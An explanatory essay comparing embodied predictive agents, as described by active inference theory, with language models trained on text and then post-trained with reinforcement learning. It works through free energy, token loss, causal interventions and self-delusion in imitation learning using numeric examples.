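# Embodied predictive agents and text-trained language models: how they differ, and whether it matters for understanding

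## Two kinds of predictor

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text. Developers adjust them to give a high probability to whatever comes next in a very large body of writing. According to an influential view in neuroscience, animals also learn by predicting, but they predict the input to their own senses, much of which depends on what they have just done.

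Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters. Some doubt that a system can understand a world it knows only from other people's descriptions. Others think that enough description may provide most of what a learner needs. In *Shared worlds, shared minds*, the neuroscientists Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) ask whether a book about carpentry can teach an AI to make a chair. The answer bears on whether a model's words connect with things at all, and on how far anyone should trust its predictions in a situation that nobody has written about. It also depends on the considerable work that developers now do on their models after training them on text.

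### A cup and a sentence

A person reaches for a coffee mug that she believes is full. Her brain sends her arm a command suited to a full mug. It also keeps a copy of that command, called an efference copy, and uses it to predict what she will feel and see, such as pressure on her fingertips, the weight of the mug, and her hand closing round the handle. But the mug is empty, so her arm rises too fast. What she feels does not match the prediction, and she slows the movement before the rim hits her teeth. If she reaches for the mug again a minute later, she lifts it more gently.

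Two corrections took place. One changed the movement while it was under way, and the other changed what she will expect next time. Both used an error that her own action had brought about, since she would have learned nothing about the weight by leaving the mug on the table. Pezzulo and colleagues take this to be the normal condition of living things. An action such as an eye movement typically precedes every sensation, they write, and even primitive organisms have signals that separate effects they caused from events that merely happened to them. (All three work on active inference, the theory that organisms reduce prediction error both by revising their model and by acting on the world. Their article is a commentary and reports no experiment.)

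Now give a language model the words "she reached for the cup and". Software cuts the text into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. The network then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes out why this simple task covers whole texts: the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. For three tokens,

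p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives "drank" a probability of 0.40, "took" 0.30, "lifted" 0.20, "knocked" 0.05 and everything else together 0.05. The next word in the training text is "knocked". The cross-entropy loss for this token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave it, so −ln 0.05, or about 3.00. If the next word had been "drank", the loss would have been −ln 0.40, or about 0.92. Training then changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If that step raised the probability of "knocked" to 0.10, the loss on this example would fall to about 2.30.

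Over many examples, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If five in a hundred such sentences continue with "knocked", the best probability for that word is 0.05. This figure describes sentences, and the frequency in real kitchens can be very different, because people probably write about cups that fall more readily than cups somebody drank from without incident. A model may still learn a lot about kitchens from prose, but the loss has no separate term for that.

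To produce text, software draws one token from the probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again. "She reached for the cup and" becomes "she reached for the cup and knocked", then "it", then "over". The only new input at each step is the token just drawn. No physical cup responds, and there is no recorded next token to compare with the output, so prediction error can't be measured during generation. Engineers call this open loop, meaning that the system produces outputs without receiving the world's response to them. The woman with the mug works in closed loop, because she observes what each action changed and uses that observation for the next action.

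### What developers do in 2026

The comparison so far fits a language model fresh from its first stage of training, called pretraining. No major developer stops there.

Pretraining is passive because others select and fix the data, and nothing the learner does changes what it receives next. The scale is partly public, because providers in the European Union publish summaries of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the highest range on the form for every medium: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, gives the same ranges for text and images and lists no audio or video. "Text-trained" is therefore a loose description of both models. For OpenAI's model it is less loose than the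 video figure suggests, since OpenAI adds that the audiovisual material was included partly as transcripts, captions or metadata, and calls the result a text-output model.

Models also wrote some of the text. OpenAI used material generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and Anthropic used material generated by its own unreleased models, as well as chats and coding sessions that users had allowed it to keep. A model's outputs can therefore reach its successor, along with users' reactions, but only as part of a fixed record.

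Some developers add a stage before they train a model on its own behaviour. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), pretraining data usually contain almost no agent interactions, which are records of a system acting and receiving results. Several recent coding models therefore go through "midtraining" on hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and agentic data. Natural sources include whole software repositories, their change histories, and logs of attempts to build programs. These logs record actions and their consequences, but a model trained on them is still learning by observing somebody else's actions.

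That changes in post-training, especially in reinforcement learning. Here the model produces attempts, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes the better attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, names the algorithm its developers used for specialist versions, Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model makes several attempts at the same task. Suppose it tries four times to repair a program, and two attempts pass the tests. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the attempts scores of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the update raises the probability of the tokens in the first two and lowers it in the others. The developers followed this with on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and training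 moves its probabilities towards those that a teacher model assigns to the same text. In both cases the data are on-policy, which means that the learner's current behaviour produces them and they change as the learner changes.

Developers now put much of their effort into building environments where models can act. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes keeping the standard algorithms and building automated pipelines for tasks with checkable solutions and for interactive environments. It credits these with essentially all of the observed improvement, though this is a developer's account of its own product. American developers disclose less about their methods. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 states that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, trying different strategies and recognising mistakes. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of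 the model, lists reinforcement learning and pretraining among the things that went into it.

Finally, a language model can be used as an agent, which in the current engineering sense means that surrounding software lets it act on something. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call that software the harness and describe the loop it creates, in which the model works out a step, calls a tool, receives the result, and bases its next step on that result. For example, a coding agent edits a file and runs the tests. If the tests fail, the harness adds the error message to the model's input, and the next edit takes account of it. This is, at least in outline, the same closed loop as in the example of the woman and the mug.

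Being passive and being open loop are therefore separate properties, and they come apart at several stages.

| Stage | Does the model's own output shape its data? | Does the world respond during the task? | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on text and images | No | No | Yes |
| Midtraining on recorded work | No | No (the record holds responses to others) | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | Yes | No (a score arrives at the end) | Yes |
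| Reinforcement learning with tools | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the attempts |
| Ordinary chat | Yes | Only when the user replies | No |
| Use as an agent | Yes | Yes | No |

"Passively trained" is accurate for the first two rows, and "open loop" is accurate for the first three and for the stretch between a user's messages. Neither term accurately describes a finished model in 2026. Pezzulo and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that generative AI is trained almost exclusively with passive methods. That may well still be true when measured in tokens, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses what share of training came from a model's own interactions. Pezzulo and colleagues also wrote that such models cannot choose what to read or ignore, which does not fit a system that browses the web and decides which page to open.

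A real difference remains in the last column. *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey by Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), warns that "closed loop" has two senses. It can mean using a model of the world while acting, or revising that model when evidence contradicts it. The woman did both in one reach. A deployed agent does only the first, because its weights are fixed, and what it learns about the task lasts only as long as the text in its input or external memory. Reinforcement learning does change the weights, but mostly in response to a score for the whole attempt, so a model that wrongly expected the tests to pass is not corrected directly for that expectation. Zhu reports that some researchers add this kind of correction by training language models to predict the results of their actions.

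### World model, grounding, understanding

All three words have several meanings in the literature, and a good part of the disagreement comes from that.

A world model is an internal representation of the states of an environment and how they change, including in response to actions. Zhu uses a broader definition, which includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Chu and colleagues use a stricter one, centered on a function from a state and an action to the next state. On their account, predicting one step well is only the lowest level, and a model becomes a simulator when its predictions stay usable over many steps, respect the laws of the domain, and shift in the right direction when the action changes. Pezzulo and colleagues treat "world model" and "generative model" as synonyms, but it helps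 to distinguish them. A generative model is an internal model that can use the inferred causes of the data a system receives to predict those data. The data are sensations for the woman and tokens for a language model, and it is disputed whether the language model represents anything like a cup when it predicts tokens.

The clause about action matters because, as Zhu points out, predictors without actions average over whatever behaviour is in the data, which limits their use for planning. Suppose a learner watches thousands of people reach for full cups. Nine in ten take the handle and spill 5 per cent of the time, while one in ten pushes at the rim and spills 80 per cent of the time. A learner that ignores the action will predict a spill rate of 12.5 per cent (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.80). That is accurate for the crowd as a whole, but someone deciding how to reach for a cup needs the rate for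 each action, and 12.5 per cent is too high for the handle and too low for the rim.

Text complicates this, because writers mention actions. "She pushed the cup by its rim and" and "she took the cup by its handle and" are different contexts, and the same next-token objective trains a model on both. Zhu shows that predicting a record of alternating observations and actions token by token means learning both which action people take in a situation and what follows from that action. He adds that a plausible continuation need not be accurate, and that ordinary pretraining doesn't guarantee accuracy for unfamiliar interventions or long chains of events.

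Grounding is whatever connects a word or an internal state to the thing it is about. The word "cup" might connect to cups through the feel of a handle, through a captioned photograph, through the success or failure of actions that depend on it, or through the habits of the people who wrote the text and had handled cups themselves. When Pezzulo and colleagues call knowledge grounded, they mean the first kind, a connection through sensation and possible actions. A language model clearly has the last kind of connection to cups but not the first, so it is not very informative to say only that models are or are not grounded.

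Understanding is harder to define, but a modest definition has the advantage of being testable. A system understands cups to the extent that it predicts and reasons correctly about them in situations unlike those it learned from, including when someone interferes. On this definition, understanding comes in degrees and can be uneven, so a system might reason well about spilling cups but badly about stacking them. The definition does not settle whether the system has subjective experience, or whether its output has meaning for the system itself or only for the people who read it. Some philosophers regard that as the real question and would not accept any test score as an answer.

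### Five ingredients of embodiment

People who say that a language model lacks a body may mean that it lacks any of at least five things. The woman at the table has all of them, so it is easy to attribute the effects of one to another. Machines often have only some of them.

The most obvious difference is sensory input. Touch, sight and the sense of where one's limbs are carry information about a cup that a sentence about it leaves out. Current models get some of this information from images. But a set of photographs is still a fixed record, so adding images to the training data changes the kind of input without making the learner less passive.

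Action-conditioned prediction means predicting what one will observe if one takes a given action, rather than what usually comes next. In principle, it does not require a body. A program can learn it from recordings of robots that people steered, if the recordings include the commands. A coding agent needs it to predict how an edit will affect the tests.

An embodied agent can also choose its own data. The woman can tap the mug, tilt it or look inside, depending on which will settle her doubt. A learner given recordings of someone else's robot has many examples of actions and their consequences, but it cannot run a trial that the recordings lack. Reinforcement learning gives a language model part of this freedom, because its attempts determine what it gets back, but developers still choose the tasks and tune their difficulty. Human children are not wholly free to choose their data either.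 Pezzulo and colleagues allow for learning that looks passive, as when a child watches a teacher, though they insist that it takes place within social and goal-directed settings.

The woman also gets fast feedback. The error reaches her while her arm is still moving, and it has a size and a direction, such as too fast or too high. A test that fails after an agent has written two hundred lines is also feedback, but it comes late and doesn't show which line caused the failure. The feedback also depends on the harness. Zhu and Cai cite work on SWE-agent, a system for repairing software, in which researchers found that the design of the commands and feedback materially affected how the agent behaved. Software does have the advantage that an agent can usually run a program again from the same starting point, which the woman can't do after spilling coffee.

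The last of the five ingredients is a body with needs. An organism has to keep its temperature, energy and much else within limits, and it senses how well it is doing. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that this biases its world model from the start, because the model has to represent what is good or bad for the organism and can leave out most of the rest. The nearest counterpart in a language model is the reward in reinforcement learning, but developers set that reward, and failing a test doesn't deprive the model of anything it needs to keep running. This ingredient is the hardest of the five to study, because an experimenter can hold an animal still or cover its eyes but cannot remove its needs and keep it alive to learn.

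## The comparison drawn by active inference theory

Active inference, the theory that Pezzulo, Parr and Friston apply to the woman and her mug, describes perceiving, acting and planning with a small family of formulas, which can be compared with the loss used to train a language model. People who accept the theory still disagree about what the comparison shows. Some use it to argue that language models lack something essential, and others that they lack fairly little.

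### Free energy

*Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2024) starts from the fact that a living thing must stay within a limited range of states. A fish belongs in water, so being on a riverbank is a surprising state for it. "Surprise" here means the negative logarithm of the probability that the organism's model gave to what it senses, the same kind of number as the loss of 3.00 on the word "knocked".

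To calculate its surprise exactly, an organism would have to add up every hidden cause that could have produced the sensation, and that is usually too much work. The theory therefore substitutes variational free energy, which *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* describes as an upper bound on surprise. Let x be the hidden state (a full or an empty mug), y the sensation, p the organism's model and q its current belief about x. Then

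F = D[q(x) ‖ p(x)] − E_q[ln p(y | x)].

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero when they are identical. The first term is the complexity of the belief, which grows as the belief moves away from what the organism expected. The term after the minus sign is the belief's accuracy, the average log probability of the sensation under that belief. Free energy is complexity minus accuracy, so a good belief explains the sensation with no more change from prior expectations than necessary.

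Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the woman was 90 per cent sure the mug was full. Full mugs feel light to her one time in ten, and empty mugs nine times in ten. She lifts the mug and it feels light.

| Her belief after the lift | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still 90% sure it is full | 0 | −2.08 | 2.08 |
| 50% sure it is full | 0.51 | −1.20 | 1.71 |
| Certain it is empty | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.41 |

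If she refuses to revise her belief, she explains the sensation badly. If she becomes certain, she explains it very well, but the penalty for complexity is so large that this is the worst of the three options. The best option is a belief of 50 per cent, which is also what Bayes' rule gives.

The same quantity can take another form:

F = D[q(x) ‖ p(x | y)] − ln p(y).

Now the first term is the distance between her belief and the one Bayes' rule would give her, and the second is surprise. When her belief is 50 per cent, the distance is zero, so the free energy of 1.71 equals the surprise, −ln 0.18. The 0.18 is the probability her model gave to a light mug (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Five Fristonian Formulae* that free energy at its minimum approximates surprise.

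This second form shows why there are two ways to reduce error. Changing the belief, which Pezzulo and his co-authors identify with perception, affects only the first term. The second term depends on the sensation, which she can change by acting but not by changing her belief. If she pours coffee into the mug, it will probably feel heavy the next time she lifts it. She originally gave that sensation an 82 per cent chance, so its surprise is only 0.20.

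The theory also explains arm movement in an unusual way. In the 2024 review, Pezzulo and colleagues propose that the motor system sends out a prediction of how the arm will feel, and reflexes then move the arm until the prediction comes true. This prediction replaces the conventional motor command used in the earlier account of the mug. The theory treats bodily regulation similarly. Di Paolo, White and colleagues (2024), in *Active inference goes to school*, give the example of a person whose brain expects a temperature of about 37 °C, and who will shiver or ask for a blanket when she senses something lower. In this theory, some expectations play the role that goals or rewards play in others.

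Di Paolo and co-authors explain that the brain weights errors by their precision, or roughly how reliable they are. Errors with a high weighting drive learning and action, while those with a low weighting have little effect.

### Scoring a plan

Free energy depends on something the organism has observed. It therefore can't rank futures that have not happened yet, as Parr and colleagues point out. For plans the theory uses a different quantity, expected free energy:

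G(plan) = −(expected information gain) − (expected log probability of the outcome under the organism's preferences).

The plan with the lowest G is the best. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* calls the two parts epistemic value and pragmatic value.

The woman now thinks the mug is as likely to be full as empty. Looking into it would tell her which, an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69. Lifting it again would gain her less, about 0.37, because the feel of a mug is right only nine times in ten. Suppose that a quick lift also knocks the rim against her teeth one time in five, whatever the mug holds, and that her preferences give a probability of 0.95 to no knock and 0.05 to a knock. The average log preference is then −0.64 for the quick lift and −0.05 for looking. G is 0.27 for the lift and −0.64 for looking, so she looks. Under this rule she can choose an action that brings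 her only information, so the theory needs no separate bonus for curiosity.

Pezzulo and his co-authors describe an active inference simulation of a real laboratory task. A subject stares at a cross on a screen. A target appears near the edge and vanishes, and after a delay a signal tells the subject to look at the place where it was. The generative model's three hidden states are where the eyes are pointing, where the target was, and which stage the task has reached. The modellers gave it a preference for the feedback "correct", which is available only in the last stage, and this preference prompts the eye movement at the right time. A lower level of the model then carries out the movement by reducing the difference between the predicted and felt positions of the eyes.

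### The same terms in pretraining

The free energy of a sensation and the loss on a token share the surprise term. Free energy contains −ln p(y), and the loss is −ln p(next token | earlier tokens). The rest of the free energy formula isn't specific to biology either. *An Investigation of the Free Energy Principle for Emotion Recognition* notes that minimising free energy is equivalent to maximising the evidence lower bound, a quantity familiar in machine learning. Pretraining differs in how many of the theory's terms it leaves out.

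A language model computes the probability of the next token directly, so its developers need neither an upper bound nor a separate belief q about hidden causes. The model's internal activity may still amount to such a belief, but the loss doesn't require one. Without q, the loss has no complexity term. Developers commonly penalise large weights during training, which one can read as a mild preference for simple models, but that penalty applies to the whole network rather than to a belief about a particular mug.

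The ordinary loss also has no precision weighting. It gives a token in a physics textbook the same weight as a token in a forum joke, although developers can approximate weighting by including some documents more often than others.

The lack of action matters more. A model in pretraining can lower its surprise only by predicting better. It can't make the text more predictable, because the next token is already in the file. Nothing in pretraining corresponds to G, the expected free energy, since there are no plans to compare. Pretraining assigns no value to information for its own sake and doesn't favor one outcome over another. A sentence in which the coffee spills gets the same loss as one in which it doesn't, if the model predicts both equally well.

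Reinforcement learning restores part of this. The reward plays roughly the role of pragmatic value, and the model's outputs now change what it receives. But the model usually gets no reward just for gaining information. A coding agent may learn to read a file before editing it because attempts that do so pass the tests more often. Under expected free energy, reading the file would also have value for the information it provides.

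Pezzulo, Parr and Friston use the missing terms as a criterion for sentient behaviour, which they define as inferring the state of the world and acting on it with a sense of purpose. They hold that a system meets this definition only if its generative model includes the consequences of action, with expectations about its own plans. The definition is explicitly neutral about subjective experience. A pretrained model fails the criterion more or less by construction. Whether an agent trained by reinforcement meets it is less clear, and would depend on what the agent has learned to predict about its own actions.

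### Which comes first, action or language

Pezzulo, Clark, Friston and others have argued that these gaps are fundamental. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, who disagree, summarize the argument in *Predictive Minds* (2023) as follows. Organisms and generative AI both rely on generative models but acquire and use them differently. An organism learns its model through purposeful interaction and by predicting how that interaction will go. This gives it a core understanding, and a sense that things matter, on which it builds everything it learns later.

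Clark (2024), in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, illustrates the contrast with his cat. Whenever he sees the cat he also sees his furniture, but neither causes the other, whereas treading on the cat's tail makes it wail and scratch. A creature that acts has to know which of these regularities it can use. Clark grants that language models can know about more than words, because writing is full of patterns in how things look, taste and sound, which give the models "a real window onto our world". He compares them to someone who has a huge library of other people's experiments but cannot run any. Clark wrote in January 2024 that the systems had no practical ability to intervene on the world. This is still true of pretraining, but no longer true of a model used as an agent.

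In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) argue that humans first learn a model of the world by acting, and then attach language to it. For example, people handle breakable things before they learn the word "fragile". Robot developers now mostly work in the opposite order, adding vision and movement to a language model already trained on text.

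Their evidence comes from five groups of brain circuits. The best developed example is the navigation system in and around the hippocampus, where place cells fire at particular locations and grid cells fire at many locations arranged in a regular lattice. Researchers have found similar activity in tasks that involve no travel. In one experiment, rats held down a lever while a tone changed pitch and released it at a target frequency. Some of the cells that respond to places also responded to particular pitches. In another experiment, people learned how competent and popular some fictional characters were. As they made inferences about these characters, scans of the same brain region showed a six-fold pattern of the kind a grid code would produce. Pezzulo and his co-authors take such findings to mean that abstract thought reuses navigation circuits.

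The other circuits connect more directly with the theory's terms. Some prepare several actions at once, such as reaching and running, which then compete. These are affordances, actions that a situation makes possible for a particular agent, and they change as the animal moves. As a lion gets closer to a gazelle, the lion becomes able to reach it and the gazelle loses its ways of escape. The noradrenaline system shifts an animal between exploring and using what it already knows, a choice the theory describes in terms of expected information gain. Another system anticipates the body's needs, and one more uses efference copies to distinguish sensations the animal causes itself from the rest.

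These findings are good evidence about how brains are organised, but weaker evidence about what any intelligent system must have. The recordings show that navigation circuits also process pitch and popularity. They don't show that a system has to learn navigation before it can reason about either, because every animal in the studies had moved through space since birth.

Some of the evidence complicates the contrast between active and passive learning. Grid-cell activity can appear before an animal has any experience of navigating. Pezzulo and his co-authors also reanalyse recordings from 109 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Although the worm was held still and got no feedback from its surroundings, its neurons cycled through patterns that correspond to crawling forward, reversing and turning. The researchers conclude that much of an animal's model is in place early on and that action then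 calibrates it. If so, evolution has done part of the learning, and it may make more sense to compare pretraining with evolution than with childhood. The analogy is loose, because pretraining optimises for predicting text rather than for survival.

Pezzulo and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that none of these biological insights is central to current AI development, and that it is unclear which are essential and which are accidents of evolution. They also don't know whether mostly passive training will run into a fundamental limit. They think active and passive learners might end up with similar representations of some domains, such as space, which is also the domain of their own best evidence. In their 2025 commentary, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston similarly wrote that agency might turn out to be unnecessary with enough varied data, although a learner confined to human data might never get beyond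 what humans know and express.

### Text as action

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov accept active inference and draw nearly the opposite conclusion from it. They argue that if reducing prediction error is enough for a brain to build a rich model of the world, it should also be enough for a language model with sufficient capacity, because language reflects the world. They regard training as the model's equivalent of perception.

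They also argue that language models can act. A model's output ends up on web pages, people carry out plans they ask it for, other software runs on what it writes, and it affects how its users think. On this view, each token in a conversation is a tiny action. The models of 2023 lacked a way to perceive the results of their actions. A new generation came out about once a year, and very little of what a model did after release was used in training the next one. They conclude that the supposed passivity of language models is "mostly a matter of degree and not a categorical difference".

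Speed can matter a great deal, though. An error signal that arrives during a reach can correct the movement before the coffee spills. Feedback on a language model's output that arrives a year later reaches a different model, mixed in with the effects of countless other outputs, and nobody can tell which output it belongs to. Kulveit and his co-authors partly allow for this, since by a tighter loop they mean one that runs faster, keeps more of the earlier model's weights and makes up a larger share of the training data.

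They forecast that developers would tighten the loop for commercial reasons and named three ways this could happen. A model's outputs could enter its successor's training data, developers could train later versions on conversations with users, or a model could learn continuously, updating its weights with every exchange.

The first two have happened, as the training summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic show. Kulveit and colleagues imagined model outputs entering the training data from the web because nobody had filtered them out, but developers now also add them on purpose. Continuous learning has not become standard, and Pezzulo and colleagues still list it among the open problems in their 2026 article.

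The loop that has tightened most is training in environments with rewards, which the forecast mentioned only in passing. Kulveit and his co-authors counted this as a minimal closed loop, because the model received nothing back from its later use. Such environments have since become a main focus of development, so the forecast was right about the direction of change and the motive for it, but less accurate about where the change would come.

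A bolder part of the forecast remains untested. Kulveit and his co-authors expected that closing the loop would lead models to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody intended this. For instance, if many people picked up a phrase from a chatbot and used it online, their writing would be easier for the next model to predict. Reinforcement learning with tools does not test this forecast, because it trains a model to gain reward, not to make its surroundings more predictable. A proper test would need a model's outputs to affect later next-token training quickly, and that loop is still slow.

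Clark agrees that AI systems that ran their own experiments would grasp the world more as humans do. He thinks they would still lack something, because many human predictions are about the state of a body that has to be kept alive. The two sides are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. They agree that feedback matters and that engineers can supply it, and disagree mainly about whether a system also needs something at stake, such as its own survival.

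### Hallucination without a vantage point

Kulveit and his co-authors also use the theory to explain why language models state falsehoods as facts. Active inference describes human perception as a constrained hallucination, in which the brain continually makes guesses and uses sensory errors to correct them. A person always receives these errors at one place and time, but a language model's training text isn't tied to any one place or time. Kulveit and his co-authors compare this text to overheard conversations that switch every few minutes to other speakers, years and settings. If somebody draws a sword and shouts that heretics must die, the listener has to allow for a history of the Middle Ages, a fantasy novel and a video game, because invented worlds matter as much as the actual one for predicting the next sentence.

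On this account, we should expect some hallucinations from a system trained to continue text with little context. The account best explains cases where the model has misidentified the kind of text it is continuing. It less obviously explains a wrong date in answer to a plain factual question, where the context is clear and the model lacks the information.

The account suggests two remedies. Developers could present training documents in a more orderly way, with a stable context. They could also help a model distinguish its own output from its input. During generation the two form a single stream, which Kulveit and his co-authors liken to a psychiatric condition in which people cannot tell their own actions from outside influences. Chat formats already partly make this distinction by marking who wrote each turn.

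### Whether the theory is testable

How much weight this comparison deserves depends partly on whether active inference could turn out to be wrong. Parr and his co-authors describe the free energy principle, on which it rests, as a mathematical statement that applies to bounded, self-organising systems at every scale, from organelles to societies. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* makes the more cautious claim that systems that persist can be described "as if" they minimise free energy. A description that fits both an organelle and a society rules out very little, which may be why Kulveit and his co-authors could so easily apply it to language models.

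Defenders of active inference look for tests of its models of particular tasks. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston write that active inference works identically in every task and that only the generative model differs. Each generative model is then a hypothesis about how people or animals do the task, and data can count against it. For example, the eye-movement model could be wrong about when and where people look. But researchers could respond by changing that model and keeping the theory, so such a failure would be only weak evidence against active inference itself.

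*The role of active inference in conscious awareness* shows how the difficulty arises. It sets out a theory that any change in what a person consciously perceives requires active inference. A stimulus that became conscious without it would challenge the theory. But the term covers so many kinds of internal control that removing them all might make the participant unconscious. This leaves the weaker prediction that reducing active inference should slow or hinder the change.

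*The two conceptions of Active Inference* traces much of the confusion about active inference to the use of the name for both an architecture for intelligent systems and a theory of agency. An ordinary language model does not have the architecture, since it does not compute expected free energy, but the theory of agency may still describe what it does. This partly explains how people can start from the same formulas and disagree about whether language models fit them.

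The formulas are therefore more useful for listing what a learner has than for proving that it needs any particular item. Only experiments that add or remove an item can show that it matters. The table below lists these items for an organism, for a language model straight after pretraining, and for an agent built by training such a model further with reinforcement learning.

| | Organism | Pretrained model | Post-trained agent |
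|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Circuits that evolution has partly set up | Random weights | Pretrained weights |
| What it learns to predict | Its own sensations, including the effects of its actions | The next token of recorded text | Mostly inherited from pretraining; reinforcement rewards results, not predictions |
| What training or learning improves | Free energy, and expected free energy for plans | Average surprise per token | Reward for whole attempts |
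| Can it change what it observes? | Yes, all the time | No | Yes, through tools and messages |
| Source of preferences | The needs of its body | None | Rewards that developers set |
| Value of information | Counts in its own right | None | Usually counts only if it leads to reward |
| Telling its own actions from outside events | Efference copies | No built-in signal | Labels in the text for turns and tool results |
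| Delay before it sees what it caused | Often a fraction of a second | It never does; a successor might | From moments to the end of a task |
| Learning while in use | Continuous | None in the weights | None in the weights; notes and context only |
| Vantage point | One body in one place | None; documents from many sources | The current task |
| Order of learning | Action first, then language in humans | Language only, or language with images | Language first, then action |

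## What goes wrong when a learner only watches

Active inference builds action into learning. Statistics and machine learning provide a separate argument for the importance of action, one that assumes nothing about brains. A system that has learned from records of other people's behaviour can misjudge the effects of its own actions, and small mistakes can lead it into situations the records don't cover. Both problems can be stated precisely in mathematical terms, which makes it possible to show when they arise and when they don't.

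### Seeing and doing

Suppose a learner watches waiters in a café and records whether they carry each coffee with one hand or two, and whether the coffee spills. Waiters spill 16.4 per cent of the coffees they carry with two hands and 11.2 per cent of those they carry with one, so it seems they should use one hand.

But the learner has not recorded how full the cups are. Waiters mostly use two hands for full cups, which spill more easily anyway. These invented figures produce the rates above:

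| Cup | Share of all cups | How often waiters use two hands | Spill rate with two hands | Spill rate with one hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 50% | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| Half full | 50% | 20% | 2% | 4% |

Using two hands halves the risk of spilling either kind of cup. If the manager made everyone use two hands, 11 per cent of coffees would spill (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02). If she made everyone use one, 22 per cent would.

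The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(spill | two hands) is the probability of a spill among the carries where the learner saw two hands. P(spill | do(two hands)) is the probability of a spill when someone sets the number of hands to two, regardless of what is in the cup. Setting a variable this way is called an intervention. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) lays out Pearl's hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining. Imagining covers questions such as whether a spilled coffee would have stayed in the cup if the waiter had carried it differently.

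Watching for longer does not help. In another café, all the cups might be equally full and the spill rate might be 16.4 per cent with two hands and 11.2 per cent with one. If waiters there also use two hands half the time, the learner's records from the two cafés will look the same however long it watches, yet the right advice is opposite. Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general version of this. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises their theorem as showing that observational data leave the effects of interventions underdetermined for almost all causal models. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) adds that the gap can be arbitrarily large.

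A learner can sometimes work out the effect of an action without acting. If it had recorded how full the cups were, it could have calculated the 11 and 22 per cent by averaging over all cups rather than over those that waiters chose to carry in a certain way. It would have to assume that nothing else, such as a waiter's experience, affects both the grip and the spilling. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) lists several such methods but calls the randomised trial the gold standard for interventional experiments. If the manager tosses a coin to decide how each cup is carried, she doesn't need the assumption, because the coin toss is unrelated to the cup or the waiter.

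The theorem limits language models less than it may seem to, because the library of other people's experiments that Clark describes records interventions. The results of an aspirin trial, for example, show what happened when somebody else assigned the pills. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that a system can learn even a strategy of experimenting from passive records, provided it can intervene once it is in use. The difference between seeing and doing causes more direct trouble when a model starts to produce the kind of data it used to predict.

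### The two boxes

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this problem with a game. One box holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is opens a box. A model then learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert was told.

In the original game the expert is always right. Suppose instead that she picks the correct box 90 per cent of the time, and that the prize is equally likely to be in either. She then opens box 1 in half of the records. A model that sees her choose box 1 should infer, by Bayes' rule, that the prize is probably there:

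P(prize in 1 | she chose 1) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

Now engineers put the model in the expert's place. Nobody tells it where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of 0.5, and the software draws box 1 at random. This choice becomes part of the model's input, just as the expert's choices did. If the model handles it in the same way, it will again give box 1 a probability of 0.9. But this time the choice came from a random draw, which carries no information about the prize. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention:

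P(prize in 1 | do(choose 1)) = 0.5.

Ortega and colleagues call the mistake self-delusion. The model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

The mistake also distorts what the model makes of real evidence. Before the box is opened, the model gets a glimpse inside that is right 70 per cent of the time, and the glimpse indicates "not here". This would happen 30 per cent of the time if the prize were in box 1 and 70 per cent of the time if it were in box 2. The deluded model arrives at

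(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79,

while the correct figure is

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.30.

Further independent glimpses with the same result would have these effects:

| Probability that the prize is in box 1 | Own choice treated as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| After choosing box 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| After one "not here" | 0.79 | 0.30 |
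| After two | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| After three | 0.41 | 0.07 |

One glimpse is a good enough reason to switch boxes, but the deluded model needs three.

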